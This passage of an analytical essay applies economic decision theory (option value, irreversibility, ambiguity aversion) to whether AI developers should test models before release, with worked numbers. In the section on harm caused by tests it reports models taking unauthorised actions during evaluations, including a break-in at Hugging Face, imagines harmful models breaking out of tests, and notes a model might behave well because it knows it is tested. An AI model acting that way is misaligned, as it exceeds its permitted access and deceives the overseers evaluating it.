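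In Pindyck's model, sunk policy costs always favor waiting more than irreversible damage favors acting early. A government can pay once to end the emissions of a pollutant for good. The annual damage from each ton changes at random, so the government knows the present damage but can't be sure of the future damage. In his worked example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, ending them costs 2 billion dollars, and each ton in the environment does 20 dollars of damage a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting once the damage reached 16 dollars. Accounting for the option to wait raises the threshold to 32 dollars, so the government should wait. Acting now would bring a net gain of 0.5 billion dollars, but the option to act later is worth 0.78 billion. If the damage were twice as volatile, the threshold would rise to about 60 dollars.

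Greater uncertainty leads to more delay even in a version of Pindyck's model where the pollutant never decays. He explains that adopting the policy commits the government to lower emissions from then on, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that assuming all the policy's costs are sunk may be extreme.

In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr also study a single sunk investment in lower emissions, but they let the amount of pollutant fluctuate at random. When the fluctuations are small, either the sunk cost or the lasting pollution can matter more, depending on how the cost of the cut compares with the damage it prevents. When the fluctuations are large enough, the lasting pollution matters more, and the government should cut emissions immediately.

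Pindyck also modelled a fluctuating amount of pollutant and still found that uncertainty favours delay. His result differs from Saphores and Carr's because his fluctuations are equally large however much pollutant there is, so cutting emissions does not reduce them. In Saphores and Carr's versions, the fluctuations grow with the amount of pollutant, so cutting emissions shrinks them. Smaller fluctuations mean lower average damage, because damage rises faster than the amount of pollutant. Pindyck expected his basic results to hold if the fluctuations were proportional to the amount, but Saphores and Carr's second version makes that assumption, and his result reverses at high volatility.

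Neither irreversibility outweighs the other in general, but Pindyck's explanation is useful for AI because it depends on which choice commits people for longer. In his model, the cautious choice is the longer commitment, but for an AI developer it is usually the shorter one. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, while a developer holding a model back for a test can change its mind the next day and lose only the time. A law that banned a type of model for ten years would be much closer to Pindyck's case. Like the temporary carbon tax, a hold that ends when the test does keeps more options open than one with no end date.

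### Why better information can justify less caution

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out when the prospect of learning favours a smaller first step. Let x₁ be the size of the first step, such as how much of a forest to clear, and let π be the probabilities the planner gives to each possible state of the world. J(x₁, π) is the best result the planner can then expect. Epstein's condition concerns ∂J/∂x₁, the gain from making the first step slightly larger.

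Better information spreads the planner's possible beliefs further apart, because it brings the planner closer to certainty one way or the other. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, restate Epstein's result that any improvement in information makes the best first step smaller if and only if ∂J/∂x₁ is a concave function of the probabilities (its graph bends downwards), and larger if and only if it is convex (its graph bends upwards). In many models the graph bends both ways, and then the effect on the first step depends on the kind of information.

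The shared example meets the condition for a smaller first step. If π is the probability that the model is harmful, releasing now brings 10 − 100π, and holding back brings the larger of 9 − 100π and 0. The gain from releasing now over holding back is therefore flat at 1 for any π up to 0.09, then falls as 10 − 100π. At the present belief of 0.08, the gain is 1. A perfect test would move the belief to 0, where the gain is 1, or to 1, where it is −90. The average gain is then 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 90 = −6.28, which is the value of the test with its sign reversed.

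Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, proves that the irreversibility effect always holds for a choice like this one, where the first step is all or nothing and completely irreversible. He also shows that the effect can fail if the planner can restore what they have damaged at a fixed cost per unit. The prospect of learning can then make the best first step either smaller or larger. The option to pay for restoration limits the loss from bad news, so some kinds of information make early development more attractive. Many AI harms can be repaired in this way, since a bank can refund fraud victims and a company can fix insecure software.

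Gollier and colleagues found another exception, involving people's attitudes to risk. In their model, people consume a product that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption. Researchers may learn more about the toxicity before the second period. Gollier and colleagues asked whether people who expect this information should consume less in the first period than people who don't.

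Expecting to learn more about a risk has two opposing effects on how much of it people should accept now. Suppose a town drinks from a well that may be slowly poisoning it, and scientists will report on the water next year. People can drink freely if the report finds the water safe and cut back if it doesn't. They can therefore expect a better future than a town that will never find out, and can accept a little more exposure now. But the report also makes their future more variable, because they will react strongly to its findings. People who dislike that variability will want to drink less now to protect themselves.

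Which effect is stronger depends on risk aversion and prudence. Risk aversion is how much someone dislikes a gamble compared with receiving its average for certain. Prudence is how strongly someone wants to save more when their future income becomes less certain. If v(c) is the well-being that people get from consuming an amount c, and each prime stands for one differentiation, the two measures are

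Absolute risk aversion: A = −v″/v′

Absolute prudence: P = −v‴/v″

Gollier and colleagues show that the prospect of better information later justifies consuming less now only if P is at least 2A. This condition is also sufficient for small risks and for risks where the damage can take only two values. For other risks, it is sufficient only within one family of utility functions. Outside that family, one can always construct a case in which better information leads to more consumption now.

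The condition is quite demanding. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that people feel the same about gambling a tenth of their income whether they are rich or poor. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where γ is relative risk aversion, so P is at least 2A only if γ is at most 1. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and it would have to be about 30 to explain the high returns on shares.

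They also ran simulations. With a γ of 0.5, the most informative research they tried cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, consumption fell below 2. With a γ of 1, learning made no difference until that restriction began to bind. With a γ of 2, the two forces worked against each other, and more information sometimes raised consumption even though the stock was irreversible. They suggest this may be why several well-known climate models, which assume a γ of 1, found that learning hardly matters.

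The shared example still holds for a single release decision by a risk-neutral developer, because Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result does not depend on attitudes to risk. The exception matters more for harms that build up with use. If people gradually lose skills by relying on AI, for example, the prospect that researchers will soon measure the loss is not enough to show that people should use AI less today.

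### What a delay can destroy

To find out how harmful a delay must be before it is better to release at once, let d be the share of the benefit that the delay destroys. The value of a perfect test is then pρ(H − B) − (1 − p)dB, which is zero when

d* = pρ(H − B) / [(1 − p)B]

In the shared example, d* is about 0.78ρ. For a fully irreversible harm, immediate release is therefore better only if delay destroys more than about 78 per cent of the benefit. If half the harm is irrecoverable, the threshold falls to 39 per cent. For harm B, with a ρ of 0.1, it is only 8 per cent, which is why the test was not worth running at the assumed loss of 10 per cent.

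| Probability of harm | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.08 | 78% | 39% | 8% |
| 0.12 | No loss is enough | 61% | 12% |

Losses from delay outweigh the benefits of a test more easily when the test is flawed. With the error rates used earlier for harm A and a probability of harm of 0.08, the threshold falls from 78 to 57 per cent when ρ is 1, and from 39 to 23 per cent when ρ is 0.5.

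Only benefits that users never get back count towards d, so d is smaller if users can do the same work later. Suppose a better model will replace this one in ten months, and users benefit equally in each month until then. Every month of delay destroys a tenth of the benefit, so the developer could spend nearly eight months testing for a fully irreversible harm, but less than four if ρ were 0.5. If the model would help doctors during an epidemic that will end in six weeks, a six-week test would destroy almost all of the benefit.

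Testing first can be the better choice even when a rival will probably release a similar model, although developers often say that such a release makes holding back pointless. Suppose that the rival's model carries the same harm whenever the developer's does, and that with probability r the rival releases it, untested, by the time the developer's test is over. If the rival does release it, the public gets the same result as from a late release without any information, which is worth 1 instead of 8.28. Testing first is therefore worth 8.28 − 7.28r on average, which is better than the 2 from releasing at once unless r is above about 86 per cent.

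The threshold would be higher if the developer could persuade the rival to hold back by showing it a bad test result. If the flaws in the two models are unrelated, the rival's release hardly weakens the case for testing, because the developer can still prevent the harm from its own model, and users lose less by waiting when they have the rival's model. The developer would lose sales, but the shared example counts benefits to everyone, and the public keeps most of the value of a sale that goes to another company.

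A careful developer might add that if it falls behind, a careless rival will have more influence over later models, which could be a serious and lasting loss. But the developer profits from believing this, so it would be better for someone outside the company to estimate how likely it is.

Effort spent on the wrong test also cannot be recovered, like the money spent on Kolstad's unneeded pollution equipment. Suppose the developer has nine staff-weeks, and the eight-week test for harm A has an even chance of being as uninformative as the test for D. As in the table of four harms, each harm has its own release decision. If the developer commits to the test for A at once, it gains 6.28 or loses 1, for an average of 2.64. That is slightly less than the 2.68 it would get from running the two-week test for C and leaving the other seven weeks unused.

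If a one-week pilot would show whether the test for A works, the developer should run the pilot first. If the test works, there is just enough time left to run it, and if it doesn't, the developer can test for C instead. This raises the average to 4.48, from 2.68 for testing for C without a pilot. But with only eight staff-weeks, the pilot would use up a week that the test for A needs, so the developer would have to choose between the two tests without it.

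Some of the effort may still be useful after a wrong choice. A team that has built a secure laboratory or trained specialists can use them for the next model, so testing is less risky than the staff-weeks alone suggest, but equipment that suits only one harm is riskier to buy.

### Delaying advanced AI

The same disagreement arises on a much larger scale over whether to delay the most powerful AI systems by years. Supporters of delay argue that the changes these systems bring will probably be irreversible and that people are still learning how the systems work, so extra time would make the world less likely to get stuck with a poor result. On this view, making an excellent future 2 per cent more likely is worth far more than reaching it ten years sooner.

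Opponents reply that all large changes are hard to reverse. The same reasoning would have counted against the industrial revolution and a great deal of social, material and moral progress, so it appears to prove too much. Supporters can answer that delay is worthwhile only if people can learn something in the meantime, which may not have been possible in the eighteenth century. They can also say that a good outcome does not show that caution would have been wrong beforehand. Both points are sound, but supporters must still show what people would learn during the delay and how it would change what they did next.

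Recent formal models differ on what can be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a firm cannot scale back, which favours starting slowly. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can fully reverse a trial release, which makes an early trial safer. Opponents of delay could fairly object to Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption where people would die because of the delay, and supporters of delay could object to the assumption of full reversal where a trial could start an epidemic.

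The two sides also differ in how many future years they count. Suppose that an excellent future is worth 1 unit a year more than the present, that a failed attempt leaves things as they are, and that a ten-year delay raises the probability of success from 50 to 52 per cent. Over the next 50 years, the expected gain is 0.5 × 50 = 25 units without the delay and 0.52 × 40 = 20.8 with it, so someone who counts only those years should oppose the delay. Over the next 1,000 years, the expected gain is 500 units without the delay and 514.8 with it, so someone who counts that far ahead should support it. The two options have equal expected gains over 260 years.

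The argument therefore depends partly on whose interests count. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a ten-year delay could cause people who are already old or ill to miss the benefit entirely, while most of the gain from waiting would go to people not yet born. If only the next 50 years count, the delay would have to raise the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, instead of 2, to be worthwhile.

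But the result changes if failure is a disaster. Suppose that each year after a failure is as much worse than the present as each year after a success is better. Without the delay, the expected gains and losses cancel, and the next 50 years are worth 0. With the delay, they are worth (0.52 − 0.48) × 40 = 1.6. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should then support the delay. The two sides could try to agree on how bad failure would be, and how much ten years of research would reduce the chance of it, before arguing about how to value distant generations.

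### Harm caused by tests

A test can also cause irreversible harm. If it causes a loss of L with probability q, its value falls by qL. The perfect test for harm A is worth 6.28 before this deduction, so if an accident would cause a loss of 100, the test is worth running only when q is below about 6.3 per cent. For harm C, the limit is about 2.7 per cent.

Developers disclosed in 2026 that models had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations, including the break-in at Hugging Face, so q is not zero. These disclosures do not show how large q is, because estimating it also requires the number of similar evaluations that passed without an accident. Testers would learn more about q if developers published both that number and the number of accidents.

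A small risk in each trial can become a large one over a whole test. In an earlier calculation, a regulator might need 915 clean trials to approve a model. If each trial had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 100, the chance of at least one accident would be nearly 9 per cent. The expected loss would be about 8.7, more than the test for A could be worth. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be about 0.9, which the developer could accept. More trials make a result more reliable, but when the trials themselves are dangerous, the best number may be smaller than reliability alone would suggest.

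An accident may also be most likely when the model is dangerous. Suppose only a harmful model can break out of the test, and half of harmful models do. If the probability of harm is 0.08, q is 0.04, and the value of the test for A falls from 6.28 to 2.28. The test is still worth running, because releasing a harmful model untested would have exposed everyone to it anyway. This argument is weaker if testers switch off safeguards that the released model would have, since the test can then cause harm that the release would not.

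Better isolation can be worth more than another test. If an accident would cause a loss of 100, reducing q from 4 to 1 per cent adds 3 to the value of the test for A, which is more than the 2.68 that the entire test for C is worth. Watching the model throughout and stopping at the first sign of trouble reduces L, for the same reason that early withdrawal reduces ρ. Testers can also begin with safer methods, such as written questions or a simulated network with no outside connection. If these give a clear answer for half of all models, only the other half need the riskier test, and the expected loss from accidents falls by about half.

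The deduction should include losses to outsiders such as Hugging Face. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate q and L, and will run some dangerous tests that it should redesign or leave out.

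## How to tell a value of learning from ambiguity aversion

Each calculation so far has used a single probability of harm, usually 0.08. Real developers seldom know the probability that precisely. A developer might know only that it lies between 0.02 and 0.14, with no idea which part of the range is more plausible. Many people would hold the model back because of this uncertainty alone. Unlike quasi-option value, this caution does not depend on anyone learning anything, but the two are easy to confuse because both come from ignorance and can favour waiting.

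Economists call a situation ambiguous when people don't know the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This is also called Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where people do know the probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a willingness to give something up to avoid ambiguity. A developer may have good reasons to be averse to ambiguity, but these differ from the reasons Arrow, Fisher and Henry gave for keeping options open, and they lead to a different testing order.

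### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people make deliberate, orderly choices that fit no assignment of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe his example, in which a person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns and wins 100 dollars if they are right. Each urn holds 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the person has no information about the mix in urn B.

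People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. Someone who prefers black from A to black from B seems to think that black has less than an even chance in B. Red must then have more than an even chance in B, so they should prefer red from B to red from A. But they also prefer red from A, so no single probability of drawing black from B can explain both preferences.

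If the person tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on, their chance of winning from urn B is exactly one half, whatever the mix of balls. The toss removes the ambiguity about their chance of winning, but they learn nothing about the urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory includes this preference for hedging as an axiom: if two bets are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

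Ellsberg thought that people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, not as if they expected the worst. In the shared example, that difference could change the decision. Releasing now is worth 10 − 100p, so a developer whose best estimate of p is 0.08 would refuse to release an untested model if it acted as though p were above 0.10.

In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, however, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison found that people were averse to ambiguity when a gain was likely but weakly preferred it when a gain was unlikely. A theory in which people are always averse to ambiguity may therefore describe them badly, though someone could still recommend it as a policy.

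### Two ways to put it into a formula

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the urn choices by supposing that the person has too little information to settle on one probability for urn B and so considers a whole set of them. They then judge each bet by the probability in the set that is worst for that bet:

Value of an act = min over P in C of E_P[u(act)]

C is the set of plausible probabilities, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the average outcome if P is correct. If the person thinks that urn B has between 40 and 60 black balls, a bet on black is worth 40 dollars at worst, and so is a bet on red. Either bet on urn A is worth 50. (This treats each dollar as equally valuable.)

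For the developer, C is the range from 0.02 to 0.14. Releasing now is worth 8 at the lower end, 2 in the middle and −4 at the upper end, so its value under the worst-case rule is −4. Never releasing is worth 0 throughout the range, so the developer refuses to release.

This rule uses only the upper end of the range. A developer that had narrowed the probability to between 0.13 and 0.14 would make the same decision as one that could only narrow it to between 0.02 and 0.14, although the first has much better evidence of danger. Because the rule uses the upper end however far-fetched it is, the decision depends on which probabilities count as plausible enough to include.

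Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give a less drastic alternative. The person attaches weights to the plausible probabilities and takes two averages:

Value of an act = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(act)])]

The inner average is the expected result if the probability π is the true one. The function φ transforms that result, and the outer average combines the transformed results using the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, the weighted probabilities reduce to one overall probability and the person is indifferent to ambiguity. If φ bends downwards, bad expected results count for more than good ones.

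Suppose the developer gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.02 and 0.14, so the average payoff from releasing now is either 8 or −4. A convenient choice for φ is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means stronger ambiguity aversion. The table shows the certain payoff the developer would find as good as releasing now.

| Ambiguity aversion (a) | Releasing now is as good as a certain |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.0 |
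| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −3.3 |
| Without limit | −4.0 |

The developer stops preferring release to refusal when a is about 0.12. In the last row, it behaves exactly as it would under the worst-case rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

The main attraction of the smooth model is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. The spread of μ represents how uncertain the developer is, and φ represents how much the developer dislikes that uncertainty. Two developers with the same evidence can have the same μ and disagree about φ, and no test result would settle their disagreement. When someone argues for holding an AI model back because "we just don't know", it is reasonable to ask whether they mean that they know little or that they dislike not knowing.

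### Two checks

Two thought experiments separate a value of learning from ambiguity aversion. In the first, the developer will learn nothing more, not even the test result. Any quasi-option value then disappears by definition, but a premium for ambiguity remains. In the second, the developer's best estimate replaces the range of probabilities, which removes the ambiguity premium but leaves the quasi-option value.

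| | Single probability of 0.08 | Worst case between 0.02 and 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2.00 | −4.00 |
| Hold back and learn nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hold back for a perfect test | 8.28 | 7.74 |

The first check uses only the top two rows, where the developer gets no test result. A developer using a single probability releases now because it has no reason to wait, while one following the worst-case rule never releases. If an argument for caution still holds without a test result, it cannot depend on the value of learning.

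The second check uses only the left-hand column, where the test is the only reason to hold back. The test raises the value of holding back from 1 to 8.28. The difference of 7.28 is the quasi-option value calculated earlier, and it does not depend on any attitude to ambiguity. Mäler likewise proves his version of the irreversibility effect using a single probability distribution throughout.

Someone who skips these checks can easily overstate the value of learning. Under the worst-case rule, testing first beats releasing now by 7.74 + 4 = 11.74. A developer with a single probability gets an advantage of only 6.28 from the same test, so nearly half of the 11.74 comes from ambiguity aversion rather than from finding out before acting.

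Some arguments for caution pass both checks because they depend on neither learning nor ambiguity aversion. If the best estimate were 0.12, releasing now would bring an expected loss of 2, and the developer should refuse even if it could learn nothing and did not mind ambiguity. Arguments from ordinary risk aversion also pass both checks, but an argument that passes both is usually about the expected size of the harm.

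The second check also depends on using the best estimate. A developer that sets the probability at 0.14 "to be on the safe side" has hidden its ambiguity premium in the probability. An outsider who sees only its release decisions could not tell it apart from a developer whose best estimate is 0.14.

Bets would distinguish the sincere pessimist from the developer using the worst-case rule. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the model proves harmful and another pays 1 if it proves harmless. The pessimist values them at 0.14 and 0.86, which add up to 1. The developer using the worst-case rule also values the second ticket at 0.86, but values the first at only 0.02, because the worst case for that ticket is a low probability of harm. These values add up to 0.88, and the shortfall from 1 indicates ambiguity aversion, as it does in bets on Ellsberg's urns.

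### A premium on correctable harms

If the ambiguity premium were a premium for irreversibility, it should vanish when the developer can undo most of the harm. For harm B in the earlier ranking (insecure code, ρ = 0.1), releasing and watching is worth 8.48 at a probability of 0.08, but 7.34 under the worst-case rule.

No learning from a test enters into either figure, and the developer can correct nine-tenths of the harm, yet the premium is still 1.14. Its general form shows why. Releasing and watching is worth B − p[B + ρ(H − B)], so moving from the best estimate to the worst plausible probability lowers it by

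Ambiguity premium = (worst p − best p) × [B + ρ(H − B)]

The premium is 0.06 × 100 = 6 for a fully irreversible harm of 100, and 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 for harm B. If ρ were 0, the premium would still be 0.6, because users lose the benefit of a model that the developer has to withdraw.

The premium grows with ρ only because a larger ρ means more damage. A largely correctable harm of 910, with a ρ of 0.1, would carry the same premium of 6 as the irreversible harm of 100. The premium for ambiguity aversion depends on how much is at stake and how poorly the developer knows the probability. An evaluator who wants to add a premium for ambiguity has to add it for insecure code as well as for pathogens.

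In practice the ranges will differ between harms. Developers have decades of experience with software misuse, but nobody has seen a language model start an epidemic, so the range for the epidemic should probably be wider. That is a good reason to give the epidemic a larger ambiguity premium, but it would apply equally to a new harm that was easy to repair.

### Irreversible choices under ambiguity

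Several economists have put ambiguity and irreversibility into one model, which lets us compare their effects. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, study a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. The firm can build now or wait until next period, when it will know whether the market is in a boom or a slump. If the firm is sure of the probability of a boom, its problem is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory.

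To illustrate their result with invented figures, suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 20 this period. Next period it will earn 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump, which are equally likely, and there is no interest. Building now is worth 20. Waiting is worth 25, because the firm will build only in a boom.

| | Build now | Wait and see |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 25 |
| More risk: earnings of 170 or 30 | 20 | 35 |
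| More ambiguity: probability of a boom between 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 | 20 |

Both changes increase waiting's lead over building now, from 5 to 15 in one case and from 5 to 10 in the other. More risk makes the patent more valuable, since the firm can profit from the better booms and avoid the worse slumps. More ambiguity makes it less valuable, and waiting's lead grows only because it loses less value than building now. The firm's decision to wait therefore doesn't show which change occurred.

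Nishimura and Ozaki extend this to a firm that can build at any time while its potential profits fluctuate randomly. The firm considers a range of profit growth rates instead of one, and κ sets the width of that range. A larger κ lowers the value of a patent in use more than it lowers the value of an unused patent, so the firm waits longer.

The band in that model never narrows, so the firm remains just as unsure about the growth rate however many years of profits it observes. While it waits, the firm learns how profits have moved and can use that information, but waiting doesn't reduce the ambiguity that makes it more cautious. The result is therefore not evidence that waiting will resolve a developer's own doubts.

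Asano (2008), in *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity*, applies the same method to pollution and finds that more ambiguity makes a government adopt a policy to cut emissions sooner. In Pindyck's similar model, more risk delays the policy. Under ambiguity, the government evaluates its options using the fastest plausible growth in the damage from pollution, which makes leaving emissions alone look worse.

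This is strong evidence that ambiguity aversion is not a form of quasi-option value. The policy in Asano's model is permanent, which Asano concedes may be extreme, yet ambiguity aversion leads the government to adopt it sooner. This happens because the worst case makes inaction look bad, whereas in Nishimura and Ozaki's model the worst case makes building the factory look bad, so ambiguity delays it. In both models, ambiguity aversion favours the choice with the better worst case, whether or not that choice keeps more options open.

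Ambiguity aversion can make people either less or more willing to invest. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, a working paper on green finance, shows that under quite general circumstances ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk. But the economist Laura Delaney reports a standard result that an ambiguity-averse investor will invest at a lower threshold than a risk-neutral one if the payoff is a single fixed sum. A likely reason is that taking the payoff ends the ambiguity that waiting would prolong.

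The same reversal can happen in the shared example. So far, the example has valued never releasing the model at exactly 0, which leaves out any uncertainty about what the world loses without it. Suppose instead that shelving the model might mean a loss of 50, because it would have helped doctors contain an epidemic, and that the probability of this lies anywhere between 0 and 0.10. The worst case for shelving is then an expected value of −5, compared with −4 for releasing untested. If no test is available, choosing the option with the best worst case now means releasing the model, even though that rule looks cautious.

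Vardas and Xepapadeas (2008), in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, use worst-case reasoning to set limits on harvesting and rules for dividing land between species. They connect the worst case to irreversibility because the least favourable probabilities may be the ones that lead to extinction. That connection is sensible for wildlife, but it depends on the ecosystem, because the decision rule has no term for whether a loss is permanent. The rule would give the same protection to a fish stock that could recover in ten years, if losing it for that long did comparable damage.

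Their method is more useful here than the connection. They work out management rules once with a single set of probabilities and once with ambiguity, then treat the difference as a measure of what precaution requires. This is the second check with a numerical result.

### Refusing free information

Free information never has negative value for a developer who uses a single probability, but an ambiguity-averse developer may refuse it or even pay to avoid it.

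Suppose the developer is certain the probability of harm is 0.08. Someone offers it an instant, free report that marks the model red or green. Such reports mark half of all models red and half green, but nobody knows how the colours relate to harm. The reports might mark every harmful model red, every one green, or some of each.

Without the report, the developer releases the model and expects a payoff of 2. If the report comes back red, the probability of harm could be as low as 0, if all the harmful models are green, or as high as 0.16, if they are all red. Under the worst-case rule, releasing is now worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the developer refuses. It also refuses if the report comes back green, by the same reasoning with the colours exchanged. The developer can foresee that it will shelve the model whatever the report's colour, so it would give up as much as 2 to avoid seeing the report.

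A developer with a single probability for each possibility would never do this. If it thought that three-quarters of harmful models get a red result, its estimate would rise to 0.12 after red and fall to 0.04 after green. It would release only after green and expect 3 instead of 2. If it had no view and treated red and green alike, its estimate would stay at 0.08 and it would ignore the report.

The problem arises because the developer's present and future choices conflict. Before the report arrives, a plan to release regardless of its findings is worth 2 even under the worst-case rule, because the overall probability is 0.08 whatever the colours mean. If the developer could commit to that plan, the report would do no damage. The developer wants to avoid the report only because it expects to abandon the plan.

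Economists can prevent the conflict by restricting the set of probabilities. Asano, for instance, uses sets with a property called rectangularity, which guarantees that the worst case today equals the worst of the worst cases the government will face later. In the example, the developer would have to combine the worst probability after red with the worst after green, and start from a range of 0 to 0.16. Before seeing any report, it would then refuse to release, and the report's value would be zero rather than negative.

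The drawback of this repair is that the developer knew the probability was 0.08 and must now behave as if it didn't. The right set also depends on which report the developer expects and when, so a different report would require a different set. That is awkward for testers, who are trying to choose between sources of information.

The coloured report is artificial, but some tests of AI models resemble it. A model may behave well in a test because it is harmless, or because it can tell it is being tested. A developer that cannot say how likely the second explanation is could end up more worried after the test whether the model behaves well or badly. The practical answer is to agree before the test which results will lead to release, and to look for a better test if none would.

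### More testing or more refusal

Ambiguity aversion can increase the value of a test, because a test reduces the developer's exposure to the unknown probability p. As p rises from 0.02 to 0.14, the value of releasing immediately varies by 12 units, while the value of running a perfect test first, 9(1 − p), varies by only about 1, from 8.82 to 7.74. The test is a hedge, somewhat like the coin in the urn example, but it also provides information.

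The effect on the ranking is more surprising. This table repeats the four harms from the earlier ranking, with the same range of probabilities for each.

| Harm | ρ | Value of test at 0.08 | No test, worst case | Test first, worst case | Value of test, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.28 | 0.00 (refuse) | 7.74 | 7.74 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.20 | 7.34 | 7.74 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.68 | 2.30 | 7.74 | 5.44 |
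| D | 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 (refuse) | 0.00 (refuse) | 0.00 |

Switching from a single probability to the worst-case rule raises the value of the test for C more than the value of the test for A. With a single probability, the test for the irreversible harm A is worth 2.3 times as much as the test for the half-correctable harm C. Under the worst-case rule, it is worth 1.4 times as much. The developer can limit its loss from A to 0 by refusing to release, so once it is pessimistic enough to refuse, further pessimism about A doesn't make the test more valuable. It would still release despite the risk of C, so further pessimism about C keeps raising the value of testing first. Harm B is worth testing for under the worst-case rule, though it was not with a single probability.

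Ambiguity aversion narrows the gap between irreversible and correctable harms when it is applied consistently to both. A developer that cites its ignorance as a reason to put irreversible harms first has probably assumed the worst case for those harms and used its best estimate for the others.

For harm D, which nobody can usefully test for, the only result is refusal. For harm A, the result also shifts to refusal as the developer becomes less sure of the probability. The next table shows the value of two tests for different worst plausible probabilities. One test is perfect, and the other is the imperfect test from earlier, which catches 80 per cent of harmful models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones.

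| Worst plausible probability | Without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Release | 6.28 | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | Indifferent | 8.10 | 5.47 |
| 0.14 | Refuse | 7.74 | 4.42 |
| 0.30 | Refuse | 6.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | Refuse | 4.50 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | Refuse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The value of both tests peaks at 0.10, where the developer is on the verge of refusing, and then falls. Above about 0.31, the imperfect test is worthless because the developer would not release the model even after a clean result. Under this rule, a developer that knows nothing about the probability has no reason to run even a perfect test, although most people would think such ignorance the best reason to investigate. It regards every probability from 0 to 1 as plausible, and in the worst case the test is certain to bring bad news.

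The worst-case rule also undervalues research into the probability itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model itself can't be tested, but that a free, immediate study of many similar models would reveal whether the true probability is 0.02 or 0.14. The study would not reveal whether this particular model is harmful. A developer that thinks the two probabilities equally likely would release at 0.02 and refuse at 0.14, for an average of 4 instead of 2 without the study, so the study is worth 2. Under the smooth model with an a of 0.2, it is worth about 2.5. Under the worst-case rule it is worth nothing, because in the worst case the study confirms 0.14 and the developer refuses, as it would have without the study.

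Whether such a study is possible depends on the kind of ignorance involved. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) examines a special case of smooth ambiguity in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Urn B fits this case if people can keep drawing balls and putting them back, and so does the rate at which a model gives insecure code, since testers can run the model thousands of times. The chance that someone will use a model to start an epidemic doesn't fit, because nobody can repeat the experiment, and a long series of tests may leave the range of possible probabilities nearly as wide as before.

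### What its defenders can fairly claim

The standard objection to ambiguity aversion is that it is irrational. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, note that it violates key axioms of rational choice, including the idea that a single set of probabilities can represent a person's uncertain beliefs, but they also call it ubiquitous in the real world. The free report example shows that the violation can matter, since the developer gives up a prospect worth 2 because of a report it knows to be uninformative as it stands.

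Defenders of ambiguity aversion answer that the axioms are too demanding for someone with hardly any evidence. Heal and Millner (2017) treat models of ambiguity as models of rational choice, designed for settings where information is poor, and argue for applying them to climate change and biodiversity loss. This defence predates the urn examples. Gilboa and Schmeidler quote the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1950 that preparing for the worst seems reasonable when an experimenter has no known probabilities to start from.

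This defence applies quite well to new AI harms, because there are few past cases against which to check an estimate of their probability. Someone who insists on 0.08 may be claiming more knowledge than anyone has. A public body might also reasonably decide not to expose people to a danger based on a guess.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* helps identify which conclusions depend on this attitude. It calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected result is at least as good as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good as the alternative's worst. For harm A, running a perfect test before release is objectively rational compared with releasing now. Testing has an expected result of 8.82, against 8 for releasing now, if the probability of harm is 0.02, and 7.74 against −4 if it is 0.14. Everyone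 who accepts the range should therefore agree to test, whatever they think about ambiguity.

Refusing to release without a test meets only the second standard, because refusal gives up 8 if the probability is 0.02. Testing for harm B also meets only that standard, because it is better than releasing and watching at 0.14 but worse at 0.02. People who accept the same evidence can reasonably disagree about both decisions, and a developer that makes either one because of ambiguity should say so.

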